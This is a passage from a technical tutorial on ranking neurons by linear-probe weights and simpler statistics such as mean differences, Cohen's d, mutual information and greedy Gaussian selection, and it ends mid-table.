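shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. This holds for every separating plane, and there are usually infinitely many.

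A ranking depends only on the proportions between the weights, so the growing length of $w$ would not affect it. But the loss no longer singles out one set of proportions, so the ranking depends on the training algorithm. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that plain gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill, approaches the direction of the maximum-margin plane, the separating plane farthest from its nearest example. It does so extremely slowly. To halve the remaining error in the direction, the loss has to fall roughly to its square, for example from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The ranking can therefore keep changing long after training accuracy reaches 100%, and may depend on when the researcher stops training.

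*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam, unlike gradient descent, approaches the solution with the largest $\ell_\infty$-margin. Both algorithms in effect maximise the smallest value of $y_i\,w\cdot h_i$ over the examples, but gradient descent does so with the sum of squared weights held fixed, and Adam with a cap on the largest absolute weight. Under a cap, a neuron that is only slightly useful can have as much weight as the most useful one, because raising one weight doesn't lower the limit on the others.

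Two examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for the positive example and (−3, −1) for the negative one, and the probe has no offset. Both examples push the weights in the direction (3, 1), so gradient descent starting from zero keeps the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and neuron 1 ranks first. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which cancels the factor of three, so the weights stay equal and the neurons tie. A probe with an L1 penalty puts all its weight on neuron 1. All three probes classify both examples correctly.

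Saying that a probe was trained with Adam does not fully specify the solution, which in general also depends on the batching and the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, processing one example at a time, reaches the same solution as gradient descent.

In the image probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the optimiser affected how the weights were distributed. Stochastic gradient descent on activations before the ReLU tended to produce a bell-shaped distribution around zero. On activations after the ReLU, the distribution was more sharply peaked, with many weights at zero. Adam tended to produce two humps, as one would expect if most weights drift toward a common positive or negative cap. A ranking can pick out the few large weights in a bell-shaped distribution, but when there are two humps, hundreds of neurons are nearly tied.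 Because the weights diverge, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only their direction.

An L2 penalty restores a single finite solution by adding a preference for small weights, which does not come from the data. When the sample is separable, that preference strongly influences which separating plane the probe uses.

### How easily a plane fits arbitrary labels

Perfect separation sounds like strong evidence that a layer encodes a property. In a space with many dimensions it can be no evidence at all, as a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 makes clear. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means roughly that no more of them share a plane than must. There are $2^N$ ways to divide them into two classes, and the number that a plane can produce is

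$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For four points in two dimensions this gives 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the four rows of the product example, the two missing labellings are the product and its reverse.

When $N\le d+1$, the formula gives all $2^N$ labellings, so a plane can fit any labels. When $N=2(d+1)$, it gives exactly half of them. The first threshold matches the VC dimension, a standard measure of a classifier's flexibility, which is the largest number of points the classifier can label in every possible way. Doimo (2025) notes in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that the VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of parameters. A probe has $d$ weights and one offset, so its VC dimension is $d+1$.

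For one layer of BERT base, with 768 hidden-state dimensions, any labelling of up to 769 examples is linearly separable, and so are half of all labellings of 1,538 examples. The share of separable labellings drops sharply around that point. If we label 1,400 examples by tossing coins, a plane separates the two classes more than 99.9% of the time. With 1,700 examples, this happens less than 0.01% of the time. For the 9,984 dimensions that Durrani and colleagues ranked together, half of all labellings are separable at 19,970 examples.

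One probe in work on hallucination neurons uses 348,160 feed-forward features and at most 2,000 training examples. That is at least 174 features per example, so some plane would separate the examples perfectly even if the labels "true" and "hallucinated" were random.

Restricting a probe to a few neurons limits this freedom. There are about $2^{1316}$ ways to choose 100 of the 348,160 neurons, and a plane in 100 dimensions can divide 2,000 points in at most about $2^{569}$ ways. Probes on 100 neurons can therefore produce no more than about $2^{1885}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, or fewer than one in $10^{34}$, so a perfect fit would be very unlikely to occur by chance. With 110 neurons, the same bound exceeds $2^{2000}$ and no longer shows that a chance fit is unlikely.

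Real activations are not quite in general position. At BERT's input, for instance, two occurrences of a word at the same position in a sentence have identical vectors, so no plane can give them different labels. Many activations also lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension. A plane may still separate them, but it may need huge weights on directions in which they hardly vary. Cover's result is therefore best used as a warning about training accuracy. It doesn't extend to accuracy on new examples, because a probe that fits random labels perfectly will still do no better than chance on those.

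### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that has memorised the label of "walk" in training will often get the word right in the test data, even though the examples are new. The random-label control that Belinkov describes guards against this. Hewitt and Liang introduced it as the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), and they call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. Each word keeps its random label throughout the corpus (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), so "walk" might be labelled an adjective wherever it appears.

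A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 7 points. One that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points, which makes it better evidence about the layer despite its lower accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity misleads. A probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a model's representations cannot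 contain information about random labels. But a word's random label depends only on the word, and language models represent words very well.

A control also has to account for shortcuts in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model reach the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

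Selectivity is one number for the whole probe, so it can't identify which neurons matter. It can show that a layer encodes a property beyond what memorisation explains, but the order of the weights may still result from the penalty or the optimiser.

### When every probe scores close to 1

A probe on a current model may pass all these checks and still provide little information. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model, for 164 elements of Python. For the element `for`, the positive examples were loops, and the negative examples contained the same word in another role, such as inside a comment or a string. The test examples had code structures absent from the training examples.

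The median accuracy of probes on the hidden state was 0.653 in the untrained network, which had random weights. It rose to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and stayed at about 0.999 from then on. Around 146 of the 164 probes scored 0.99 or higher, and the worst scored 0.902. Probes given the harder task of distinguishing `for` in a loop from `for` in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) also had a median of 0.999.

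The counting effect does not explain these scores. There were at most 2,880 prompts per element and 2,240 hidden-state dimensions, so a plane could have fitted almost any labelling of the training prompts. But probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 on the test examples, which is chance. A token's role is linearly decodable from the model's hidden states, and becomes so early in training. The evidence comes from one model and generated prompts in one programming language, so it is not yet clear how general the pattern is.

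If such near-perfect accuracy is general, it causes two problems for neuron rankings. Accuracy can no longer show which layer or checkpoint represents a property best, because all of them score about the same. And a probe that scores 0.999 on new examples has almost certainly separated its training data, in which case the penalty and the optimiser shape its weights. Wilam found that the probe's margin, the distance of test examples from the plane, still varied. Its median rose from 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. But the margin is also a single number per probe, so it doesn't show which neurons are important.

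### What a non-linear probe gains and loses

A non-linear probe can find what a plane misses. For the product label it is enough to compute

$$|h_1+h_2|=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)+\text{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2)$$

which is 2 when the neurons agree and 0 when they differ. A probe with two hidden units of its own can do this, and so could the next feed-forward layer of the model. On real data, Hewitt and Liang found multi-layer probes more accurate than linear ones at predicting which words in a sentence depend on which. Lee and colleagues cite a probe based on distances between activation vectors that recovered syntactic structure better than comparable linear probes in several languages.

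Researchers disagree about what such gains mean. If the question is whether the information is present, a more flexible probe gives a better answer. But a flexible probe may also combine two neurons that the model never combines, in which case only the probe computes the label. Control tasks address part of this concern. Hewitt and Liang could make their multi-layer probes more selective with a small loss of accuracy on word dependencies, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, often did not improve selectivity.

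The main problem with using a non-linear probe to rank neurons is that it has no single weight per neuron. In the formula above, raising neuron 1 raises the output when $h_1+h_2$ is positive and lowers it when the sum is negative, so its effect has no fixed sign. Adding up a neuron's weights into all the hidden units does not solve this, because the scale of a hidden unit's input weights is arbitrary, as it is for a ReLU neuron in the model itself. A probe based on distances has no neuron weights, because its weights are attached to training examples.

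One alternative is to score neurons in pairs. A BERT layer has 294,528 pairs, few enough to search, and the search would find the product label. But the 348,160 features of the hallucination probe form about 61 billion pairs, many of which would fit 2,000 examples well by chance. If a label is the product of three neurons, every pair scores zero, just as every single neuron did for the product of two.

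## Why a large weight need not mean much information

Even when a linear probe classifies new examples almost perfectly and has a single best solution, it can give some of its largest weights to neurons that contain no information about the label, and almost no weight to neurons that contain a lot. Both happen because the probe fits all its weights together, so each weight depends on how its neuron is correlated with the others.

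### A neuron that only cancels noise

Let $s$ be the signal that a probe should read, and let $d$ be a distractor, meaning variation in the activations that has nothing to do with the signal. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent, that both have variance 1, and that two neurons have the activations

$$h_1 = s + d, \qquad h_2 = d$$

Neuron 2 alone is useless for predicting $s$. But $h_1 - h_2$ equals $s$ exactly, so the best linear readout has the weights $w = (1, -1)$. A ranking by absolute weight therefore gives the two neurons the same rank.

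The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and often treat the weights as a map of where the brain does something. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Here $d$ might be a heartbeat that two sensors both pick up. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the two sensors contains the signal.

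The uninformative neuron can even have the larger weight. If neuron 2 contains no signal, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(h_1,h_2)}{\text{Var}(h_2)}$$

With $h_2 = d/2$ the ratio is −2, because the probe has to double neuron 2 to cancel the distractor in neuron 1. In a two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Within each class the covariance of the channels is −0.30 and the variance of channel 2 is 0.15, so the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Both weights are positive, so the sign of a weight doesn't reveal a distractor either.

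*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two-neuron example to show that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If we move the signal from neuron 1 to neuron 2, the activations become $(d,\, s+d)$ and the best weights become (−1, 1). All the information has moved to neuron 2, but the absolute weights have not changed. If we instead leave the signal in neuron 1 and double the distractor there, the best weights become (1, −2) and neuron 2 ranks first.

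Distractors also seem to matter in real networks. Kindermans and colleagues compared the input weights of individual neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, with directions learned from the data. The learned directions captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weights did.

This distorts a ranking less when more neurons share the distractor. Suppose 50 neurons each contain $d$ plus independent noise of the same variance. The probe then uses all of them to cancel $d$, and each gets about a fiftieth of neuron 1's weight, too little to rank near the top. The risk is greatest when a single neuron contains the distractor with little noise.

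### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector like (1, −1) a filter, because it describes how to extract the signal from the activations. A pattern describes how the signal appears in the activations. Each entry is the amount one neuron changes when the signal rises by one unit. In the example, the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and you can't tell from a single weight which of the two its neuron is there for.

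For a probe with one output, the filter and the covariance matrix of the activations are enough to compute the pattern, up to scale:

$$a = \text{Cov}(h)\,w$$

In the two-neuron example this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and neuron 2 correctly drops to zero. The formula works because entry $j$ of $\text{Cov}(h)\,w$ is the covariance between neuron $j$ and the probe's output $w\cdot h$. Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is unique if we require the remaining variation in the activations to be uncorrelated with that output. The correction is still in use in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and keeps only the absolute values, since correlations between sources and the penalty on the weights can affect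 the signs.

For a yes-or-no label, the corrected ranking is almost the same as one that needs no probe. If the probe minimises squared error without a penalty, its pattern is exactly proportional to $\mu_1-\mu_0$, the difference between the average activation vectors of the two classes. For a logistic probe, it is only approximately proportional. The correction therefore turns a joint analysis of all the neurons back into a separate score for each one, so a neuron no longer scores higher for cancelling noise.

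A pattern still depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 shrinks its weight but makes its pattern entry ten times as large. A pattern ranking on raw activations therefore favours neurons with large activations. Dividing each entry by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations turns it into a correlation with the output (up to a common factor), which doesn't depend on units.

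The correction also does not show whether the probe detects the intended property. For a concept such as "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe on their image network and collected 50 images without a horse that the probe wrongly labelled as containing one. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those 50 images from ordinary images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way classified the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a context, had a similarity of 0.44.

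Much of a normal probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to accompany the concept, such as scenery. These things help predict the label, so they are not distractors in the sense above. They also shift the class averages, so neither Haufe's correction nor a mean-difference ranking removes them. Using better examples, such as pairs of images that differ only in the concept, can remove them.

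### Does the cancelling neuron matter?

One can object that neuron 2 is important once neuron 1 is known. Neuron 1 alone accounts for half the variance of $s$, and the two together account for all of it. In the two-class example, adding channel 2 to channel 1 raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Because the classes are normally distributed, this means accuracy rises from 93% to 99%. Channel 2 removes most of the errors left by channel 1, so it would be odd to call it unimportant.

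The objection is right for some uses of a ranking. With $k = 2$, the ideal ranking defined earlier would place the pair of neurons 1 and 2 above the pair of neuron 1 and a noisy copy of it, but a pattern ranking would put neuron 2 last. A researcher who wants a small set of neurons for an accurate probe has reason to keep neuron 2, while one who wants to know where the signal appears should leave it out.

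The model itself may also depend on neuron 2. If a later layer subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, altering neuron 2 will change the model's output, even though neuron 2 alone encodes nothing about $s$. But the probe's weights are not evidence that this happens, because they only describe what can be read from the activations.

### Informative neurons with little weight

An informative neuron can also get a small weight when other neurons contain the same information. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, studied this problem partly because genes on the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. They proved that L1 has no unique solution for two identical predictors, because the penalty is the same however the two share the weight.

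When two neurons are near-copies, an L1 probe has a definite solution, but that solution can depend on noise. With two predictors, the gap between their L1 weights depends on the angle between the label vector and the difference $h_1 - h_2$, which may be only noise for near-copies. Shrinking this difference does not change its angle, so the gap need not close even as the correlation approaches 1. A slightly different sample could therefore make the probe keep the other neuron. A zero weight from an L1 probe is poor evidence that a neuron is uninformative, since the probe may have kept a near-copy instead.

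L1 regression also selects at most as many predictors as there are examples, even when more are informative.

An L2 term, which splits weight evenly between exact duplicates, does nearly the same for near-copies. For standardised predictors with correlation $\rho$ and elastic-net weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie show that the gap between the weights is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

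so it vanishes as the correlation approaches 1. But if ten near-copies share a weight of 1, each gets about 0.1, and all ten rank below a less informative neuron that has a weight of 0.2 to itself. A researcher who keeps only the top few neurons may then miss the whole group.

The two errors can also combine. Suppose 50 neurons all have the activation $s+d$ and a 51st has the activation $d$. The probe that recovers $s$ exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each of the 50 neurons a weight of 0.02 and the last one a weight of −1. The last neuron then ranks first, with an absolute weight 50 times that of any other, although it is the only one that contains no signal.

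### One formula for both errors

Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\text{Cov}$ within each class. If we write out the two densities and take the logarithm of their ratio, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid y=1)}{p(h\mid y=0)} = w\cdot h + \text{constant}, \qquad w = \text{Cov}^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

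If the activations in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier is more accurate than linear discriminant analysis. An unpenalised logistic probe approaches the same weights as the number of examples grows. Linear discriminant analysis starts with the difference in each neuron's mean activation between the classes, which scores each neuron separately, and then adjusts these scores for the correlations between neurons.

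Two neurons with variance 1 in each class are enough to produce both errors. The table shows the weights for various mean differences and within-class correlations. It also shows the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only neuron 2, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Mean differences | Correlation | Weights | Accuracy of neuron 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) | 93% |
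| (3, 3) | 0.9 | (1.6, 1.6) | 93% |
| (3, 2.7) | 0.9 | (3, 0) | 91% |
| (3, 2.4) | 0.9 | (4.4, −1.6) | 88% |
| (3, 0) | 0.9 | (15.8, −14.2) | 50% |

In the second row, the neurons are partly redundant, and their weights fall by about half even though there is no penalty. In the third row, neuron 2 alone is correct 91% of the time but gets a weight of exactly zero because it adds nothing to neuron 1. In the fourth row, neuron 2 is more active when the property is present, but its weight is negative, so a researcher who keeps only positive weights would discard it. In the last row, neuron 2 has by far its largest weight, although its accuracy is no better than chance.

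The weights are guaranteed to be proportional to the mean differences for every label only if the neurons are uncorrelated within each class and have equal variances. Standardising the activations can equalise the variances but does not remove the correlations. For some labels, the weights can be proportional to the mean differences by coincidence even without these conditions, as in the second row, where the neurons are interchangeable.

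A strong L2 penalty brings the two rankings together as well. At the minimum of the penalised logistic loss, the slopes of the loss and the penalty have to balance, which gives

$$2\lambda_2 w = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

As $\lambda_2$ grows, the weights shrink and every prediction $p_i$ approaches the overall share of positive examples. The right-hand side is then proportional to $\mu_1-\mu_0$, so the weight ranking becomes the mean-difference ranking. Zou and Hastie describe a similar limit for the elastic net, where a very large L2 term means each predictor is scored separately. $\lambda_2$ therefore partly determines how much the correlations between neurons affect the ranking.

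### Stability of weights and mean differences

In theory, weights should also be less stable than mean differences, because they depend on the inverse of a large covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests this on 150 probes that predict whether a hidden state will lead the model to the right answer. The probes cover 25 tasks and three layers in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and all use an L2 penalty and standardised activations. For each probe, the paper converts the weights back to raw units and compares them with the pattern and the mean difference.

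The pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The weights were at a median angle of more than 70 degrees to the pattern, with a median cosine of 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

The paper also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the lowest cosine similarity between any two of the five versions.

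| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are medians over the probes. Any two of the five versions share three quarters of their training questions, so weights from separate questions would probably agree less. Part of the difference may come from the penalty, because the procedure chose its strength separately for each version. The cosines compare whole vectors of hidden-state dimensions, not the order of the neurons. In raw units, a few dimensions with extreme values can dominate a cosine, so a value of 0.99 does not guarantee that the rest of the ranking is as stable.

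*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the two halves of the data cover different topics. For English text and the last token's activations, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights in a model labelled E2B, and 0.877 and 0.676 in one labelled E4B. Mean differences were unreliable for Yoruba in E2B, where their agreement was only 0.105 and that of the weights was about zero. According to the paper, the comparison depends on its choice of layer and on a fixed penalty strength.

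A stable ranking is not necessarily correct, since a method that always listed the neurons in numerical order would be perfectly stable. But an unstable ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to identify particular neurons, because another sample of the same data may give different ones.

### From filter to pattern on Waterbirds

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how useful filters and patterns are. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In their training images, every land bird was on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained classifiers on the frozen activations of DINOv2, an image model, and penalised them for relying on a chosen background direction, which forces the classifier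 to use the bird if the direction is right.

In theory, the pattern is the better choice for this purpose, because the activations move along it when the background changes. A linear classifier therefore ignores the background only if its weights are at right angles to the pattern. A classifier whose weights are at right angles to the filter may still respond to the background.

The difference between filter and pattern also matters when we delete information. In the two-neuron example, if we remove the component of the activations along the filter (1, −1), both neurons end up with the activation $s/2+d$. The signal $s$ is still there, and neuron 2 now contains it too. If we remove the component along the pattern (1, 0) instead, only $d$ is left.

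To move gradually from filter to pattern, Fel and colleagues chose the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}$$

where $R^2(v)$ is the squared correlation between the background label and the activations' position along $v$, and $V(v)$ is the variance of the activations along $v$. At $\gamma=0$ only the correlation counts, and the result is the filter. At $\gamma=1$ and with equally common classes, the product equals $\left(v\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)\right)^2/4$, which is largest when $v$ points along the mean difference. As $\gamma$ grows further, $v$ turns toward the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the label.

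Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 61% for linear classifiers and 63% for non-linear ones at the filter end, lower than with the direction of an ordinary logistic probe. It rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. Near $\gamma = 1.5$, the non-linear classifier did about 1.5 points better than with the mean difference, while the linear one did about as well with either, so the mean difference is one of many directions that work.

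Patterns suit this task because it depends on how the activations move when the background changes. The filter would have been better for detecting the background as accurately as possible with a linear readout, since it maximises $R^2$.

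## Rankings from simple statistics, without a trained linear probe

If a mean difference works about as well as a corrected probe, researchers can skip the probe and score each neuron directly from its activations and the labels. This way of choosing variables is older than neuron analysis. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) links interest in it to fields such as gene expression analysis, where a dataset can have tens or hundreds of thousands of variables.

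Most of these scores rate each neuron separately, so they miss neurons that are informative only in combination with another, such as the two neurons of the product label or a neuron that cancels a distractor.

### Differences between averages

For a yes-or-no label, the mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by $|\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}|$, the gap between neuron $j$'s average activations in the two classes. Antverg and Belinkov call this method Probeless, and they extend it to labels with several values by summing over pairs of values:

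$$r_j=\sum_{z,z'}\left|q_j(z)-q_j(z')\right|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on words whose label is $z$. Computing the ranking takes one pass over the data and a sort.

Summing the differences over all pairs of values gives higher scores to neurons that divide the values evenly. Suppose a label has ten values, which form 45 pairs. A neuron whose activation is one unit higher for one value than for the other nine differs on 9 pairs, while a neuron whose activation is one unit higher for five of the values differs on 25. The second neuron ranks far above the first, even if the first is the best neuron for its one value.

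Some versions drop the absolute value. Fan and colleagues define the score as a neuron's average activation on the concept minus its average on everything else, so a neuron with strongly negative activations on the concept ranks at the bottom instead of near the top.

The mean difference also ignores how much a neuron varies within each class. Dividing by the within-class standard deviation $s_j$, pooled over the two classes, gives the standardised difference, or Cohen's $d$:

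$$d_j=\frac{\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}}{s_j}$$

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses this as one of several scores for finding emotion-sensitive neurons in a vision-language model. It then merges the rankings by each neuron's position. A neuron missing from one list gets the worst possible position in that list.

The F-statistic does the same job for a label with $V$ values. It divides the variation between the class averages by the variation within the classes:

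$$F_j=\frac{\sum_z n_z\left(q_j(z)-\bar h_j\right)^2/(V-1)}{\sum_z\sum_{i\in z}\left(h_{ij}-q_j(z)\right)^2/(n-V)}$$

where $n_z$ of the $n$ examples have the value $z$ and $\bar h_j$ is the neuron's overall average. With two classes, $F_j$ equals $d_j^2$ times a constant that depends only on the class sizes, so both scores produce the same ranking. They cost hardly more than the mean difference, and multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 does not change them.

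Scores based on averages miss neurons whose activation changes with the property but whose average activation does not. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when the property is absent and 2 or −2, equally often, when it is present. Its average is 0 in both classes, so its mean difference, $d$ and $F$ are all zero, even though its activation always determines the label.

### Scores that use more than the averages

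Mutual information detects that neuron. It is

$$I(h_j;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid h_j)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(y\mid h_j)$ is what remains once we know the neuron's activation. If the classes are equally common, the neuron in the example has the maximum score of 1 bit. But a linear probe on that neuron alone could not separate the classes, since the negative examples lie between the two groups of positive ones. A ranking by mutual information can therefore put neurons near the top whose information no plane can read.

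It is also harder to compute, because activations are continuous and we have only a sample of them. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* uses the distances from each example to its nearest neighbours to estimate how densely the activations are packed, both overall and among examples with the same label. The mutual information estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two densities.

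Intersection over union (IoU) starts by turning each neuron into an on-off switch. A neuron is on when its activation exceeds a threshold $\delta_j$, usually a high percentile of its own activations:

$$\text{IoU}_j=\frac{\#\{i: h_{ij}>\delta_j \text{ and } y_i=1\}}{\#\{i: h_{ij}>\delta_j \text{ or } y_i=1\}}$$

Counting takes little compute, but the score ignores all variation below the threshold, including any information in a neuron's negative values. The threshold also limits how high a neuron can score. If a property applies to 20% of tokens and each neuron is on for 1% of all tokens, no neuron can score above 0.05.

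*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists IoU and the F1 score separately among the measures that earlier studies used to judge whether a description fits a neuron. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "on" examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property for which the neuron is on). IoU and F1 always give the same ranking at the same thresholds, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

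A neuron's own AUROC, with its activation as the score, can be computed without choosing a threshold. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares selection by this score with selection by an L1 probe. The paper keeps neurons that have an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 and also pass a strict significance test. If the activations in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so units and extreme values don't distort it. But it misses the neuron that is 2 or −2 on positive examples, which scores exactly 0.5.

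### One classifier per neuron

The two remaining methods do fit classifiers, but neither gives every neuron a weight in one joint linear probe. The simpler of them fits a separate logistic classifier for each neuron,

$$p=\sigma(w_jh_j+b_j)$$

and ranks the neurons by how well their classifiers predict the labels, usually by log-likelihood. Each fit has only two parameters, but there is one fit for every neuron and label. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, point out that for $k=1$ this exhaustive search finds the same neuron as optimal sparse probing. The guarantee does not extend to larger sets. If the best neuron has nine near-copies, the top ten will consist of ten neurons with almost the same information.

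### The greedy Gaussian method

Greedy selection can avoid near-copies by adding, at each step, the neuron that most improves the set chosen so far. With an ordinary probe this means retraining for every candidate. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 hidden-state dimensions takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, give 37,893, which is the total for 51.)

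Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, solved this with a classifier that they need to fit only once. For each value $v$ of the label, they estimate the average $\mu_v$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ of the activation vectors, and treat the activations as normally distributed. The distribution of any subset $S$ of the neurons is then also normal, and its parameters are simply the matching entries of $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule turns these distributions into predictions:

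$$p(v\mid h_S)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h_S\mid\mu_{v,S},\Sigma_{v,S})}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(h_S\mid\mu_{v',S},\Sigma_{v',S})}$$

The search starts with an empty set of neurons. At each step, it computes the log-likelihood of held-out labels with each remaining neuron added in turn, then keeps the neuron that gives the highest value. It repeats this until the set has 50 neurons. This still takes tens of thousands of evaluations, but no retraining. A prior distribution on $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ keeps the estimates usable when there are fewer examples than neurons.

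Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two classes can be curved. The method can detect the neuron that is 2 or −2 on positive examples, since its variance differs between the classes. It can also represent the product label, where the covariance of the two neurons is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. But the greedy search may miss that pair, because neither neuron improves the predictions without the other.

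Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to grammatical properties in 36 languages. For most properties, around 35 of the 768 hidden-state dimensions in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to roughly match the method's best result. In fastText, a set of static word embeddings, around 10 were enough. Two BERT dimensions largely separated English past-tense words from present-tense ones.

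The method's main weakness is that it assumes activations are normally distributed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that are informative about whether a Portuguese word is singular or plural, but whose joint distribution is far from normal. Their method had not favoured this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution.

The Gaussian assumption also causes larger errors as the set of neurons grows. Stańczak and colleagues estimated how much information random sets of BERT dimensions contain about a property, as a share of the property's total uncertainty. The true share can't be negative, and adding a neuron can't reduce it. The Gaussian classifier's estimate averaged −0.15 for 10 neurons, −3.97 for 100 and about −1,067 for all 768. The classifier tended to be more accurate than the competing probes, so the negative estimates came from extreme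 confidence in its wrong predictions, which log-likelihood penalises without limit. The greedy search also selects neurons by log-likelihood, so the neurons it ranks late may be the ones that lower it least.

Stańczak and colleagues proposed a linear alternative. They train a single probe while randomly switching off subsets of its inputs, so that the same weights work reasonably well for any subset. This avoids retraining the probe for each subset, but it performs worse. On six properties, their better version recovered 21% of the uncertainty from random sets of 50 neurons, compared with 36% for probes retrained on each set.

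### Three neurons in three orders

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, with normally distributed activations, and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, A and C have a correlation of 0.9, and B is independent of both. The last column of the table gives the weights from linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the mean differences for these correlations.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Within-class standard deviation | Standardised difference | Discriminant weight |
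|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 21.1 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
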